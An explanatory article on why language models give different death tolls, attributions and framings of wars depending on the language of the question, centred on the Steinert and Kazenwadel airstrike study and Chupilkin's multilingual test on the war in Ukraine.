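# Why language models answer differently about wars, protests and contested history depending on the language of the question

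## How one model can hold several accounts of the same event

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and a single model usually handles dozens of languages. When a question is about wars, protests or contested history, the *query language* (the language in which the user asks it) often affects the content of the answer as well as the language of the answer. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked about the same airstrikes in the languages of both sides and got lower death tolls in the attacker's language. Clark and Kiderra, in *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*, describe research in which chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

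A language model stores what it learns in parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a table with a row for each event. Its account of an airstrike exists only as a tendency to continue certain words with certain other words. The way developers build models allows these tendencies to differ considerably between languages.

### From web pages to an answer

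The first stage of training is *pretraining*. Developers collect a *training corpus*, a body of text that consists mostly of web pages, along with books and Wikipedia. It usually contains more English than any other language. A common source is Common Crawl, an open archive that has gathered web pages for 18 years (Princeton SPIA, 2026). The training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction for the next piece of text with the piece that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual piece slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. The model learns facts as a by-product. If many pages give the same death toll after a town's name and a date, that toll becomes a likely continuation of that name and date. No step in pretraining checks whether an Arabic report and a Hebrew report of the same night agree.

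The pieces are called *tokens* and are common words, parts of words or sometimes single characters. The model receives each token as a number, not as letters. Languages that share an alphabet share many tokens, so a place name spelled the same way in Turkish and Kurmanji Kurdish, which both use Latin letters, can reach the model as the same numbers. Hebrew and Arabic have no letters in common, so their words for Gaza arrive as unrelated sequences, and the model has to learn from context (translated pages, texts that mix languages, similar neighbouring words) that both name the same place. It has a great deal of such context for Gaza but may have almost none for a village that the news mentioned twice.

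Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a question, it may well write more questions instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common on the web. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other models give to its output. This stage uses far less text than pretraining but still shapes much of what a user sees, including whether the model gives a single number, how heavily it hedges and which requests it refuses.

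Even the finished model does not have one fixed answer to a question. Take an invented event: a shell hits the market in Orsava, a border town that does not exist, and a user asks how many people died. At the point where the number belongs, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "12", 0.3 to "20" and 0.2 to "9". The software then draws one of them at random. A setting called *temperature*, written $T$, controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token. The software raises each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

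$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.6$ they become roughly 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, and as $T$ approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. So at 0.6 two people who ask about Orsava in the same language can easily get different tolls, and a single pair of answers in two languages is weak evidence about the effect of language.

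### Why a fact may stay in one language

A question shifts the model's predictions towards text that resembles it, including text in the same language. If pretraining has produced a representation of the event that several languages share, a detail from Arabic pages can appear in a Hebrew answer. Otherwise, the answer to a Hebrew question draws mainly on what Hebrew pages contained.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested this by controlling a model's training text. They took a model trained on English text and trained it further on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that named any of 437 people, places and other subjects. Then they tested it in Persian on facts about those subjects. Most of the facts that the model got right in English did not carry over, and facts about subjects that were rare in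 the English text hardly carried over at all. The model was tiny by current standards, and transfer between English and Persian is hard because the two scripts share no tokens. The experiment shows that knowledge learned in one language can fail to transfer to another, but it did not measure how often that happens in a large commercial chatbot.

*Skill Issue* (2026), summing up earlier work, notes that even when a model's knowledge looks consistent across languages, it is often stored separately for each language, with no shared version. When the copies come from different pages, nothing ensures that they match. They will still agree on the boiling point of water, but they may differ on a disputed airstrike, so one model can hold several accounts of the same event.

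### What can change with the query language

Suppose users ask about the shell in Orsava in both the town's language and the language of the army across the border. Four things can differ. All the answers below are invented.

| What differs | Answer in the army's language | Answer in the town's language |
|---|---|---|
| The figure | 9 people died | 20 people died |
| The attribution | A shell of unknown origin | The army's artillery |
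| The framing | Militants kept weapons near the market | Families were shopping for a holiday |
| Whether the model answers | Many runs deny that a shell fell | Nearly every run describes the shelling |

*Attribution* means saying who carried out an event or is responsible for it. *Framing* is the choice of words, causes and victims used to present the event, and researchers have to break it into parts before they can measure it. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia's language editions describe wars, looks at the power, agency and sentiment that a text attaches to each combatant, which roughly mean who appears strong, who acts, and how favourably the text treats them.

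Each of the four differences can occur without the others. Two answers can agree that 12 people died but blame opposite sides, or blame the same side while only one mentions children.

An *evasive answer* denies the event or describes a different one. Steinert and Kazenwadel did not count a plain "I do not know the number" as evasive, but they left both kinds of answer out of their averages. Leaving out evasive answers changes the result. If half the answers in the army's language deny the shelling and the other half give 9 dead, the average is 9 when the researcher drops the denials and 4.5 when the researcher counts them as zero deaths. An answer that describes the wrong event is arguably worse than no answer, because it gives the user a false account without warning.

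### The standard experiment

Most measurements follow one pattern. In Steinert and Kazenwadel's version, which used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, it goes like this:

1. The researchers write a question that fixes the attacker, the date and the place. One of theirs asks how many people died in the Turkish airstrike on Midyat on 8 August 2015.
2. The model itself translates the question into the query language, at temperature zero so that the translation is reproducible. It also translates a short instruction that casts it as an expert in quantitative military history.
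3. In a fresh session that contains only the query language, the researchers' script puts the question 50 times at temperature 0.6.
4. The model translates the answers back into English. This step is *back-translation*, and it lets one person read answers from every language.
5. The researchers read the answers and record by hand the numbers of dead and injured, the civilians among the dead, and whether the answer was evasive. Native speakers check a random sample for translation errors.

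The 50 runs account for the randomness of sampling. The spread of the answers shows how much the model's output varies on one question, and a higher temperature would widen it, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about the true death toll. Repeated answers about one airstrike also can't show how the model answers about others. The design therefore needs many events as well as many runs, and the study used 50 airstrikes drawn at random from each of two conflicts.

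Some of their choices limit what can be concluded from the numbers. They first tried the usual instruction, which tells the model it is a helpful assistant, but dropped it because too many answers gave only inexact quantities, more so in some languages than in others. They also picked the wording that most often produced a figure, so their results describe the answers a user would get by pressing for a number. The question also names the attacker, so this design cannot properly test whom the model blames, which would require a question that leaves the attacker unnamed.

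Back-translation preserves figures fairly well, so death tolls are a good place to start. Framing is harder, since a translator can turn "fighter" into "militant" without anyone noticing. It is also slow to code, because asking about 50 airstrikes in two languages, with 50 runs each, produces 5,000 answers for one conflict alone. Researchers can use a *model judge* for this work, which is a language model that rates or compares the answers of another. A judge is cheap and fast, but it was also trained on text that covers some languages much better than others, and people still need to check a sample of its ratings.

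### The record of deaths

To ask models about real events, researchers need a list of events with dates, places and estimated deaths. They usually use the Georeferenced Event Dataset from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University in Sweden. The current version covers the world from 1989 to 2025 (Högbladh, 2026, *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*). It includes an event if an organised actor used armed force against another organised actor or against civilians, and at least one person died as a direct result at a specific place and date. It gives low, best and high estimates of deaths for each event.

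The estimates come largely from news reports. Every month, Uppsala's staff search the international newswires and the BBC's translations of local media, then use local outlets, reports by non-governmental organisations and social media to fill gaps. For Turkey, they consult both the interior ministry and the armed wing of the PKK, the Kurdish group that fought the Turkish state. Their sources for Israel include the newspaper *Haaretz* and the Palestinian agency Wafa. They count conservatively, using a table to convert reporters' vague words into numbers. "Dozens" becomes 24, "many" becomes 3, and "neutralized" becomes 0 unless the context shows that it means killed.

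The result is probably an undercount. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, asked 13 of the programme's coders how many people they thought had really died when the dataset gave a particular number. Their answers implied about two deaths for events recorded with one, and about 130 for events recorded with 100. These expert guesses cover only events that some source reported. Vesco and colleagues also warn against reading the low and high estimates as a confidence interval. The two figures reflect what the sources claim and how reliable they are, and in about half of all records the low estimate equals the best one.

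Gaps in the record matter less when researchers only compare answers across query languages. If a model gives 9 dead in one language and 20 in another for the same shell strike, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the true number. The gaps matter more when researchers judge which answer is closer, because a match with the record only shows agreement with what journalists and monitors managed to report, and much of that reporting may also be in the training data. The record also limits which events researchers can ask about. They can't ask about an airstrike that no outlet or monitor noticed, so these experiments test models on the better-documented part of a war.

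### The question of causes

Unequal news coverage in the training corpus may explain some or all of the difference between a model's answers in different languages. If the Arabic press reports a strike at length and the Hebrew press barely mentions it, a model that learns from both will have more to repeat in Arabic, and it may be doing nothing more than repeating that coverage.

There are rival explanations for these differences. Governments may have shaped the coverage that the model learned from. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, found more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though it reports this as a correlation. The model may also confuse events and give the toll of a famous attack for an obscure one, even when the right figure was in its training data. Or the developer's post-training may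 lead the model to hedge, refuse or choose its words differently between languages. Some of the difference may not come from training. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and find different pages in different languages, and a clumsy translation can change the question.

Researchers can test these explanations because each implies different results. If the model repeats the press, the toll it gives in each language should follow what newspapers in that language printed about that particular strike. If it fails to match facts to events, it should give tolls that no newspaper printed for that strike. If state control matters, extra training on government-scripted news should change the answers. If the gap comes from post-training, it should be smaller or absent in the same model before that stage. The results are unlikely to be clear-cut, because one cause can strengthen another.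 For example, if the Hebrew press hardly covered a strike, the model has little to learn from in Hebrew and is also more likely to confuse that strike with a better-known one.

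## Death tolls of airstrikes in the languages of the two sides

The most detailed numbers on query language and war come from Steinert and Kazenwadel's airstrike study, published in the *Journal of Peace Research* (online in November 2024, in print in July 2025). For 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians, GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls in Hebrew than in Arabic. For 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, it gave lower tolls in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a widely spoken form of Kurdish. Both gaps were about a third, but the exact meaning of that figure depends on a formula in the paper's notes.

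### Why these two conflicts

Steinert and Kazenwadel found airstrikes in the Uppsala dataset by searching for records whose source articles mention one. Airstrikes suit the study because they usually kill people and the two sides often dispute how many. Of the warring parties studied, only the Israeli and Turkish governments have professional air forces, so there is little doubt about who attacked. The researchers also asked about arrests, but the model gave too few numbers to analyse. They left out wars involving English-speaking countries because language models perform much better in English. In an early version of the study, a 2023 preprint, they also excluded the war in Ukraine because people speak Russian in both countries.

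The amount of training text in a language can't alone explain why the lower toll appeared in the attacker's language in both conflicts. In the first conflict, the attacker's language is much the smaller one, with about 9 million speakers of Hebrew against about 380 million of Arabic. In the second it is the larger one, with 90 to 100 million speakers of Turkish against 15 to 20 million of Kurmanji. If a model gave lower tolls in languages with less training text, the Hebrew answers would be lower than the Arabic ones, as they were, but the Kurmanji answers would also be lower than the Turkish ones, and they were higher. The opposite rule, that tolls are lower in languages with more text, fits Turkish and Kurmanji but not Hebrew and Arabic.

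That is a good control for a study with only two pairs, but the number of speakers is only a stand-in for the amount of text on the web. It also doesn't measure how much each language's press wrote about these particular strikes, which could matter a great deal even if total volume does not. The researchers describe the two conflicts as possible "most likely cases" for finding such a gap, because the language divide is so clear. The gap may well be smaller where the sides share a language.

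### What a gap of 34% means

On average, Steinert and Kazenwadel report, the tolls were 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji. Most readers would take the first figure to mean that when the Arabic answer is 100 dead, the Hebrew answer is 66. The formula works differently. For each strike $i$, the researchers average the tolls that the model gave in each language, which yields $x_{i,\text{arab}}$ and $x_{i,\text{heb}}$. They divide the difference between these two figures by the mean of the two, and then average the results over the $N$ strikes for which the model gave a toll in both languages:

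$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_{i,\text{arab}}-x_{i,\text{heb}}}{0.5\,(x_{i,\text{arab}}+x_{i,\text{heb}})}$$

In the invented shelling of Orsava, the death toll is 20 in the town's language and 9 in the army's. The gap is the difference, 11, divided by the mean, 14.5, which is 76%. In ordinary percentages, 9 is 55% below 20, and 20 is 122% above 9. The formula always gives a result between those two percentages, up to a maximum of 200% when one count is zero.

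Steinert and Kazenwadel chose this version because it is less sensitive to outliers. A strike with a toll of 2 in Hebrew and 40 in Arabic counts as 181% in their average, but would count as 1,900% if they averaged the percentage increase from the Hebrew figure to the Arabic one. The formula also treats the two languages alike, so neither has to be the baseline. Each strike counts equally, however many people died in it, so the result doesn't show how far apart the two languages would be on the combined toll of all 50 strikes.

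If every strike had the same ratio between its two tolls, a gap of 34% would mean a toll of 83 in Hebrew for every 117 in Arabic. The Hebrew toll would be 29% lower than the Arabic, or the Arabic toll 41% higher than the Hebrew. For Turkish and Kurmanji, the same conversion gives 28% lower or 40% higher.

The conversion is only approximate because the ratio between the two tolls varies from strike to strike. Suppose the model gives 10 dead in both languages for one strike, and 10 in Turkish and 20 in Kurmanji for another. The two gaps are 0 and 67%, which average to 33%, the same as the study's result. The Turkish toll is then on average 25% lower than the Kurmanji toll, and the Kurmanji toll is on average 50% higher than the Turkish one. Many other combinations would give the same average gap, so readers can't calculate the ordinary percentages exactly without the tolls for each strike.

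The 34% figure has been reported in both directions. In the study's abstract, the tolls are 34% *lower* in the attacker's language. The University of Zurich, in *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, quoted Steinert as saying that the estimates were 34% *higher* in Arabic, and Swissinfo reported Arabic figures "one-third higher". These can't all be right as ordinary percentages, because if the Hebrew figure is 34% lower, the Arabic one is 52% higher, and if the Arabic figure is 34% higher, the Hebrew one is only 25% lower. "About 29% lower in Hebrew" is the better short version, with the caveat about unequal ratios.

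The figures after the ± sign are standard errors, which describe how much the average would move if the researchers drew another sample of strikes. Doubling them gives a rough 95% range, from 12% to 56% for Hebrew and Arabic and from 9% to 57% for Turkish and Kurmanji. It is therefore fairly certain that GPT-3.5 has a gap in this direction, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The errors also imply that the gap varied a lot from strike to strike. If most of the 50 strikes entered the average, a sizeable minority must have had the higher toll in the attacker's language.

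The preprint, which covered ten strikes per conflict with ten runs each, shows some of these exceptions. The Arabic toll was higher for eight of the ten Israeli strikes and lower for one, and for the remaining strike the model gave a toll only in Arabic. Seven of the ten Turkish strikes had a higher toll in Kurmanji, two did not, and one had a toll only in Kurmanji. The preprint's headline figure, 27 ± 11%, circulated from July 2023 until the journal version replaced it.

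| | 2023 preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per conflict | 10 | 50 |
| Runs per strike in each language | 10 | 50 |
| Gap between Hebrew and Arabic | 26 ± 9% | 34 ± 11% |
| Gap between Turkish and Kurmanji | 28 ± 12% | 33 ± 12% |
| Evasive answers in Hebrew and Arabic | 29 and 5 | 50 and 7 |
| Evasive answers in Turkish and Kurmanji | 38 and 0 | 52 and 0 |
| Answers per language, from the design | 100 | 2,500 |

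The rise from 27% to about 34% is well within the margins, so the larger sample confirms the first result but does not show a bigger effect. Oddly, the margins did not narrow. With five times as many strikes, they should have shrunk by more than half unless the added strikes varied much more than the first ten. The preprint describes its margins only as standard deviations, so the two sets of margins may not measure the same thing.

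### Answers that deny the strike

The averages leave out evasive answers, of which GPT-3.5 gave 50 in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurmanji. A user who asked in Turkish about Kurds killed by a Turkish airstrike could instead get a story about 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave, which appeared in many of the evasive Turkish answers. The story goes back to February 2021, when the PKK executed 13 Turkish captives in a cave in Iraq.

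The article gives these counts without a denominator. Fifty strikes with 50 runs each make 2,500 answers per language. On that basis, about 2% of answers were evasive in Hebrew and in Turkish, 0.3% in Arabic and none in Kurmanji. In the preprint, which had 100 answers per language, 29% were evasive in Hebrew and 38% in Turkish. Such a large drop is hard to explain by the choice of strikes alone.

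It also casts doubt on Steinert and Kazenwadel's claim that counting evasive answers as zero deaths would push the gap above 50%. If only 2% of the Hebrew answers are evasive and they are spread evenly over the strikes, counting them as zeros raises the gap from 34% to about 36%. Even if all 50 evasive answers concern a single strike, the gap reaches only about 37%, provided that most of the 50 strikes entered the average. With the preprint's counts, the same rough calculation gives 54% for Hebrew and 73% for Turkish. The preprint already contains the "more than 50 percent" sentence, so it may be left over from that smaller experiment. Or the researchers may have counted other answers without a number as zeros too, since they note that vague answers were also more common in the attacker's language. Either way, the gaps of 34% and 33% are better supported than the larger figure.

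Steinert and Kazenwadel attribute the denials to thin coverage. They suggest that when too few pages in a language mention a strike, the model answers about another event or denies that the strike took place. All the strikes in the sample entered the Uppsala dataset through international media reports, so the denials do not come from a lack of reporting worldwide. The absence of denials in Kurmanji is harder to explain this way, because Kurmanji probably has the least training text of the four languages. Perhaps Kurdish outlets covered the strikes well enough to make up for the shortage. Or a model trained on little Kurmanji text may just accept the question's premise, that Turkey struck a certain town on a certain day, and give a plausible number. In that case, we could infer little from the absence of denials about how well the model has learned the event.

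The preprint compares chatbots with ordinary search engines. A Hebrew search for an obscure strike may return few pages, but they still appear at the top, whereas a chatbot's denial leaves the user with the impression that nobody died.

### Civilians, children and "terrorists"

To see what else changes with the language, the researchers asked a broader question, "What happened in the Israeli airstrike on date X in location Y?", and told the model it was a helpful advisor instead of a military historian. They counted words in the translated answers and recorded by hand how often the answers mentioned civilians, children and other victims.

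| What the answers mention | Arabic compared with Hebrew | Kurmanji compared with Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | More than twice as often | About 50% more often |
| Killed children | 6 times as often | 10 times as often |
| Female victims | 3 times as often | No figure |
| International norms | United Nations: 13 mentions against none | "Human rights": 33% more often |
| International condemnation | 11 times as often | No figure |
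| The word "terrorist" | Over 6 times as often in Hebrew | 8% more often in Turkish |

The most common words also differ. "Hamas" ranks fourth in the Hebrew answers but is not in the top 15 in Arabic. A word stem for the Kurds or Kurdistan ranks fourth in Kurmanji but is missing from the Turkish list. "Innocent" appears only in the Kurmanji answers.

These ratios fit the death tolls, since answers in the language of the people under attack describe more victims and more harm to civilians. But every ratio in the table also appears in the preprint, so they almost certainly come from the original ten strikes per conflict rather than the article's full sample of 100 strikes. Some of the underlying counts must be small, since the United Nations was mentioned 13 times in all. A sample of ten strikes can also mislead. In the preprint, the Hebrew answers gave slightly more *injured* people than the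 Arabic ones, and the researchers suggested that Hebrew sources might describe as injured people whom others count as dead. With 50 strikes, the difference reversed. The sixfold difference in mentions of children is unlikely to disappear in a larger sample, but the 8% difference in uses of "terrorist" could easily be noise.

### Where the wrong numbers come from

Lower tolls in Hebrew could simply mean that the Arabic press prints higher ones. Steinert and Kazenwadel checked this against LexisNexis, a commercial archive of newspapers. For each Israeli strike, they searched articles from the day of the strike and the next three days for the Arabic word for "airstrike" and the place name. They read the articles in Google's translation to find the toll of that particular strike, and checked that they had the right one by comparing details such as the time of day and the victims' identities with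 the Uppsala record. They discarded cumulative tolls, which add up the dead from several attacks.

The death tolls in the Arabic press matched those in the Uppsala dataset, but GPT-3.5's Arabic answers for the same strikes were well above both. So the model was not repeating what Arabic newspapers had printed in the days after the strikes.

An Arabic newspaper and Uppsala's dataset may agree because both rely on the same report, so the match is weaker evidence of the true toll than it seems. Uppsala's staff also read news from the region, and Vesco and colleagues report that for 76% of all events in the dataset, the staff had only one death toll from a trusted source. This overlap matters less for explaining the model's answer, because the model gave a higher toll than the one in the reports it could learn from, whether or not those reports were right.

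Steinert and Kazenwadel state that the death tolls GPT-3.5 gave in both Hebrew and Arabic exceeded those in the Arabic press, although their chart shows only the Arabic answers. If so, the Hebrew figures, which were lower, were on average closer to the record. This fits poorly with the paper's warning that citizens of the attacking state may underestimate the human cost. An Israeli user who got a number from GPT-3.5 would typically have got one higher than journalists had reported, and would have underestimated the toll mainly when the model denied the strike. The Uppsala figures are probably an undercount, so the overstatement may be smaller than it appears. But two people asking about the same strike in Hebrew and Arabic would still have got different numbers, neither of them reliable.

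Steinert and Kazenwadel propose that the model fails to connect a strike with its own death toll and instead gives the toll of a more famous attack or a cumulative toll. Famous attacks tend to be deadly, which would push the numbers up. The attacks that get the most coverage also differ between Arabic and Hebrew, which would make the error differ by language. This explanation fits the results, but it remains an inference because the researchers did not trace any wrong number back to the attack it came from.

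By contrast, Turkish news sources in the archive gave a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, an attack on Sinjar in Iraq on 15 August 2018. The only report mentioned one death, while the Uppsala dataset records five. This is direct evidence of sparse coverage in the attacker's language, and it could explain why the model so often denied strikes or described other events when answering in Turkish. It can't easily explain the tolls the model did give in Turkish, since there were hardly any Turkish press figures for it to learn.

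The largest gap in the analysis is that neither LexisNexis nor Factiva, a similar archive, carries Hebrew or Kurdish newspapers, so the researchers could not compare the press of the two sides in the same conflict. They argue that if biased coverage were the main cause, the Arabic press would have differed from the international record. That addresses exaggeration in Arabic newspapers, but the Hebrew answers could still have been lower because the Hebrew press printed lower tolls or mostly wrote about strikes with few deaths. A training corpus also differs from an archive of newspapers from the four days around a strike, because it contains later summaries, blogs, social media posts and the cumulative tolls that the researchers discarded.

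Steinert and Kazenwadel also compared the sentiment of the model's Arabic answers about five Israeli strikes with that of the Arabic news articles, using four standard word lists that score words as positive or negative. The model's answers were consistently more negative. The researchers suggest that one-sided text from social media and blogs may have influenced the model. A simpler possible explanation is that a short answer about what happened in an airstrike consists mostly of words about attacks and deaths, while a full news article also covers ceasefire talks, statements and background. Five strikes are too few to choose between the two explanations.

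Steinert and Kazenwadel explain the differences by the model's failure to match strikes with death tolls and by the attacker's press not reporting the dead. Their evidence supports the first explanation mainly for the Arabic figures and the second mainly for the Turkish denials. They have data on only one side of the gap between Hebrew and Arabic tolls, the study's best-known result.

### Newer models and the war in Gaza

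GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Steinert and Kazenwadel also tested its successor, GPT-4, on ten of the strikes from each conflict. GPT-4 again gave higher tolls on average in Arabic and Kurmanji, and gave evasive answers more often in Hebrew and Turkish. Overall, it gave fewer evasive answers than GPT-3.5, but also fewer precise tolls. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages the model from inventing facts when it has little information, and they call the result tentative. The article doesn't report the size of the gap between languages for GPT-4.

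No published study appears to have repeated the airstrike experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown, and the 34% figure can't be assumed to describe them. A repeat would not be hard to set up, because Steinert and Kazenwadel published their query script and the data from the first version.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four newer open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), namely Gemma 3, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers asked simple factual questions in several languages, 20 times each, and compared the spread of answers between languages using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two spreads are identical. The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. By topic, it was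 lowest for capital cities, at 0.13, and reached 0.41 for people's occupations. So models of this generation still give different facts in different languages, especially where the fact is less clear-cut. This is only indirect evidence about death tolls, because none of the questions concerned casualties and these distances can't be converted into differences between casualty figures.

Models also differ from one another on this conflict. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tests whether a model gives the same facts to users from different demographic groups. Of all its topics, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict produced the widest spread between models, with both the most and the least consistent results. The benchmark doesn't vary the language of the question, but it shows that a result for one company's model is a poor guide to another's, and Steinert and Kazenwadel tested only OpenAI's.

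Since October 2023, several people have tested chatbots on the war in Gaza, mostly on blame, wording and sources. In *The Bias in the Machine*, a paper for the European Consortium for Political Research, Ram put politically sensitive prompts to three major chatbots. She asked in Hebrew from Israel, in Arabic from Lebanon and from Israel, and in English from the United Kingdom. Their answers differed notably in the facts presented, the parties held responsible and the sources used. They also relied heavily on official state institutions, even where these had spread contested or misleading claims.

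Chatbots can adjust their answers to a user's location as well as to the query language, and a comparison of Hebrew in Israel with English in Britain changes both at once. Ram's study can in principle separate the two influences by comparing Hebrew with Arabic queries from Israel, and Arabic queries from Israel with those from Lebanon. Her abstract describes the study as exploratory and doesn't give the sizes of the differences, so it supports the claim that accounts of the war vary but can't be compared with the 34%.

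A test by Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how brands and countries appear in chatbot answers, did not isolate the effect of language. Ynetnews reports in *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* that the company sent ChatGPT identical prompts from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. The answers in Israel focused on self-defence and terrorism, those in Turkey on the regional balance of power, and those in Spain on human rights, with sources such as Amnesty International and *El País*. Location, language and the web pages the chatbot found all varied together, and Ynetnews gives no figures. Whitebox also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it argues that anyone who wants to influence such answers must work on the sources chatbots use.

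The most recent wartime comparison dates from March 2026, during the war with Iran. Researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to eight prompts in English and Persian about antisemitism and the conflict, according to Israel National News. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that Persian answers from several of the models did not mention the current war and gave outdated or hypothetical accounts. When the researchers asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini's English answers referred to the 2026 war by name.

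This resembles the denials in the airstrike study, and it happened with chatbots that people were using this year. But the war was missing from answers in Persian, the main language of Iran, whereas GPT-3.5's denials came mostly in the attackers' languages. Persian also has much less text on the web than English, and the ADL's comparison has no second pair of languages with the sizes reversed. It therefore can't separate the effect of scarce Persian text from any effect of the sides in the war. Steinert and Kazenwadel's choice of conflicts at least partly separated the two.

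## Blame and framing in answers about the war in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian don't separate the two sides of the war in Ukraine, because many Ukrainians write in Russian, as do Russian exiles and opponents of the Kremlin. If a model's answers reflect the views of the people who write in a language, answers about the war should differ less between Russian and Ukrainian than answers about the airstrikes do between Hebrew and Arabic. Researchers have still found differences. They have mostly asked models about responsibility, motives and disputed claims, so their results concern blame and framing more than death tolls.

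### Twenty statements in 112 languages

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had three commercial models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) score their agreement with twenty statements about the war. In September 2026, he put each statement to each model ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores. Mandarin counts as two of the languages because he used both simplified and traditional characters.

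The statements form ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian framing of one topic. In the pair on responsibility, one statement puts substantial blame for the full-scale war on NATO's expansion and the other puts it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Other pairs concern the motives for the invasion, Crimea, sanctions, Western military aid and peace terms.

To compare languages, Chupilkin calculates a *balance* for each model in each language:

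$$B = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(R_t - U_t\right)$$

$R_t$ is the model's average agreement with the pro-Russian statement on topic $t$ over the ten repetitions, and $U_t$ is its average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian one. A balance of −100 means full agreement with every pro-Ukrainian statement and none with any pro-Russian statement, and 100 means the reverse. He then averages the three models' balances.

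On claims to Crimea, the pro-Russian statement bases Russia's claim on historical ties, and the pro-Ukrainian statement bases Ukraine's on its internationally recognised borders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives these statements 15 and 85 in one language, a difference of −70, and 25 and 70 in another, a difference of −45. Its answers favour Ukraine in both languages, but less strongly in the second. If the other nine topics had the same differences, the balances would be −70 and −45, very close to what Chupilkin found for Ukrainian and Russian.

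| Query language | Balance | Distance from the average country (−47.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 | 22.57 towards Ukraine |
| Swedish | −53.87 | 5.95 towards Ukraine |
| Russian | −44.97 | 2.95 towards Russia |
| Mandarin | −42.72 | 5.20 towards Russia |
| Sango | −27.31 | 20.61 towards Russia |

In every language, the three models together give higher agreement scores to the pro-Ukrainian statements than to the pro-Russian ones, even in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic, where the difference is smallest. "Russia-leaning" in Chupilkin's results therefore only means less pro-Ukrainian than in other languages. The 25.52-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian combines two differences: in Russian, the models agree more with the pro-Russian statements and less with the pro-Ukrainian ones. This works out at about 13 points per statement on a 100-point scale.

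Most of that gap comes from the answers in Ukrainian. Chupilkin gives every country the average score of its official languages, and these country scores have a standard deviation of 4.72 points. The Ukrainian score is almost five standard deviations from the average country's, whereas the Russian score is less than one. Russian is fairly ordinary in these models, so the gap alone doesn't show that Russian pulls them towards the Kremlin's view.

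The overall level of the scores means less than the differences between them, because the level depends on which statements Chupilkin chose. One pair of statements concerns whether Russia was justified in using military force to keep Ukraine out of NATO and whether Ukraine was justified in seeking membership. Someone with no sympathy for either government could think the application was justified and the use of force was not. A balance of zero wouldn't be neutral or correct, because some statements concern settled points of international law. Chupilkin notes that his labels describe which side an argument favors, not whether it is true.

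The balance also cannot show how blame in particular changes with the language, because Chupilkin reports one score over all ten topics and no separate result for the pair on responsibility. He recalculated the country scores ten times, leaving out a different pair each time, and the order of the countries barely changed (the rank correlation with the full version was at least 0.989). This is partly automatic, because each recalculation keeps nine of the ten topics, but it rules out a single odd pair producing the whole pattern.

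### The match with opinion polls, votes and aid

Chupilkin mapped the country scores and found the most pro-Ukrainian ones concentrated in Europe. Ukraine came first, followed by Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland. The Central African Republic was at the other end, where he also lists Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos. He then compared the scores with three outside measures of where countries stand on the war.

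| Outside measure | Countries | Correlation with the balance | Correlation after merging countries with the same languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable views of Russia (Pew survey, spring 2024) | 35 | 0.569 | 0.644 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes, 2022–2023 | 183 | 0.384 | 0.448 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP, to June 2026 | 41 | −0.707 | −0.724 |

Where the official languages bring out less pro-Ukrainian answers, the public tends to like Russia more, the government tends to abstain or vote against Ukraine at the UN, and donors give less aid. Squaring each of these correlations gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, which is about half for aid, a third for opinion and 15% for the votes. The figure for the votes was bound to be low, because countries with the same official language get the same score. Cuba and Chile, for example, both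 have Spanish, so they get the same score however they vote.

The correlations are also less precise than they look. Chupilkin gives a 95% range of 0.441 to 0.623 for public opinion, but that range only covers the choice of topics and the randomness of the answers, because he keeps the countries fixed. If we treat the 35 countries as a sample, the standard formula gives a range of roughly 0.29 to 0.76, which is still clearly above zero.

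### Propaganda and other explanations of the pattern

Chupilkin suggests that information warfare could produce this pattern. Russia and Ukraine both spread their accounts of the war in many languages, some of that text enters the training corpus, and the models reproduce it. For the last step he relies on the *Nature* study of state media control, which showed that extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media can change a model's answers. He offers this as a possibility and says he did not trace any narrative through training data.

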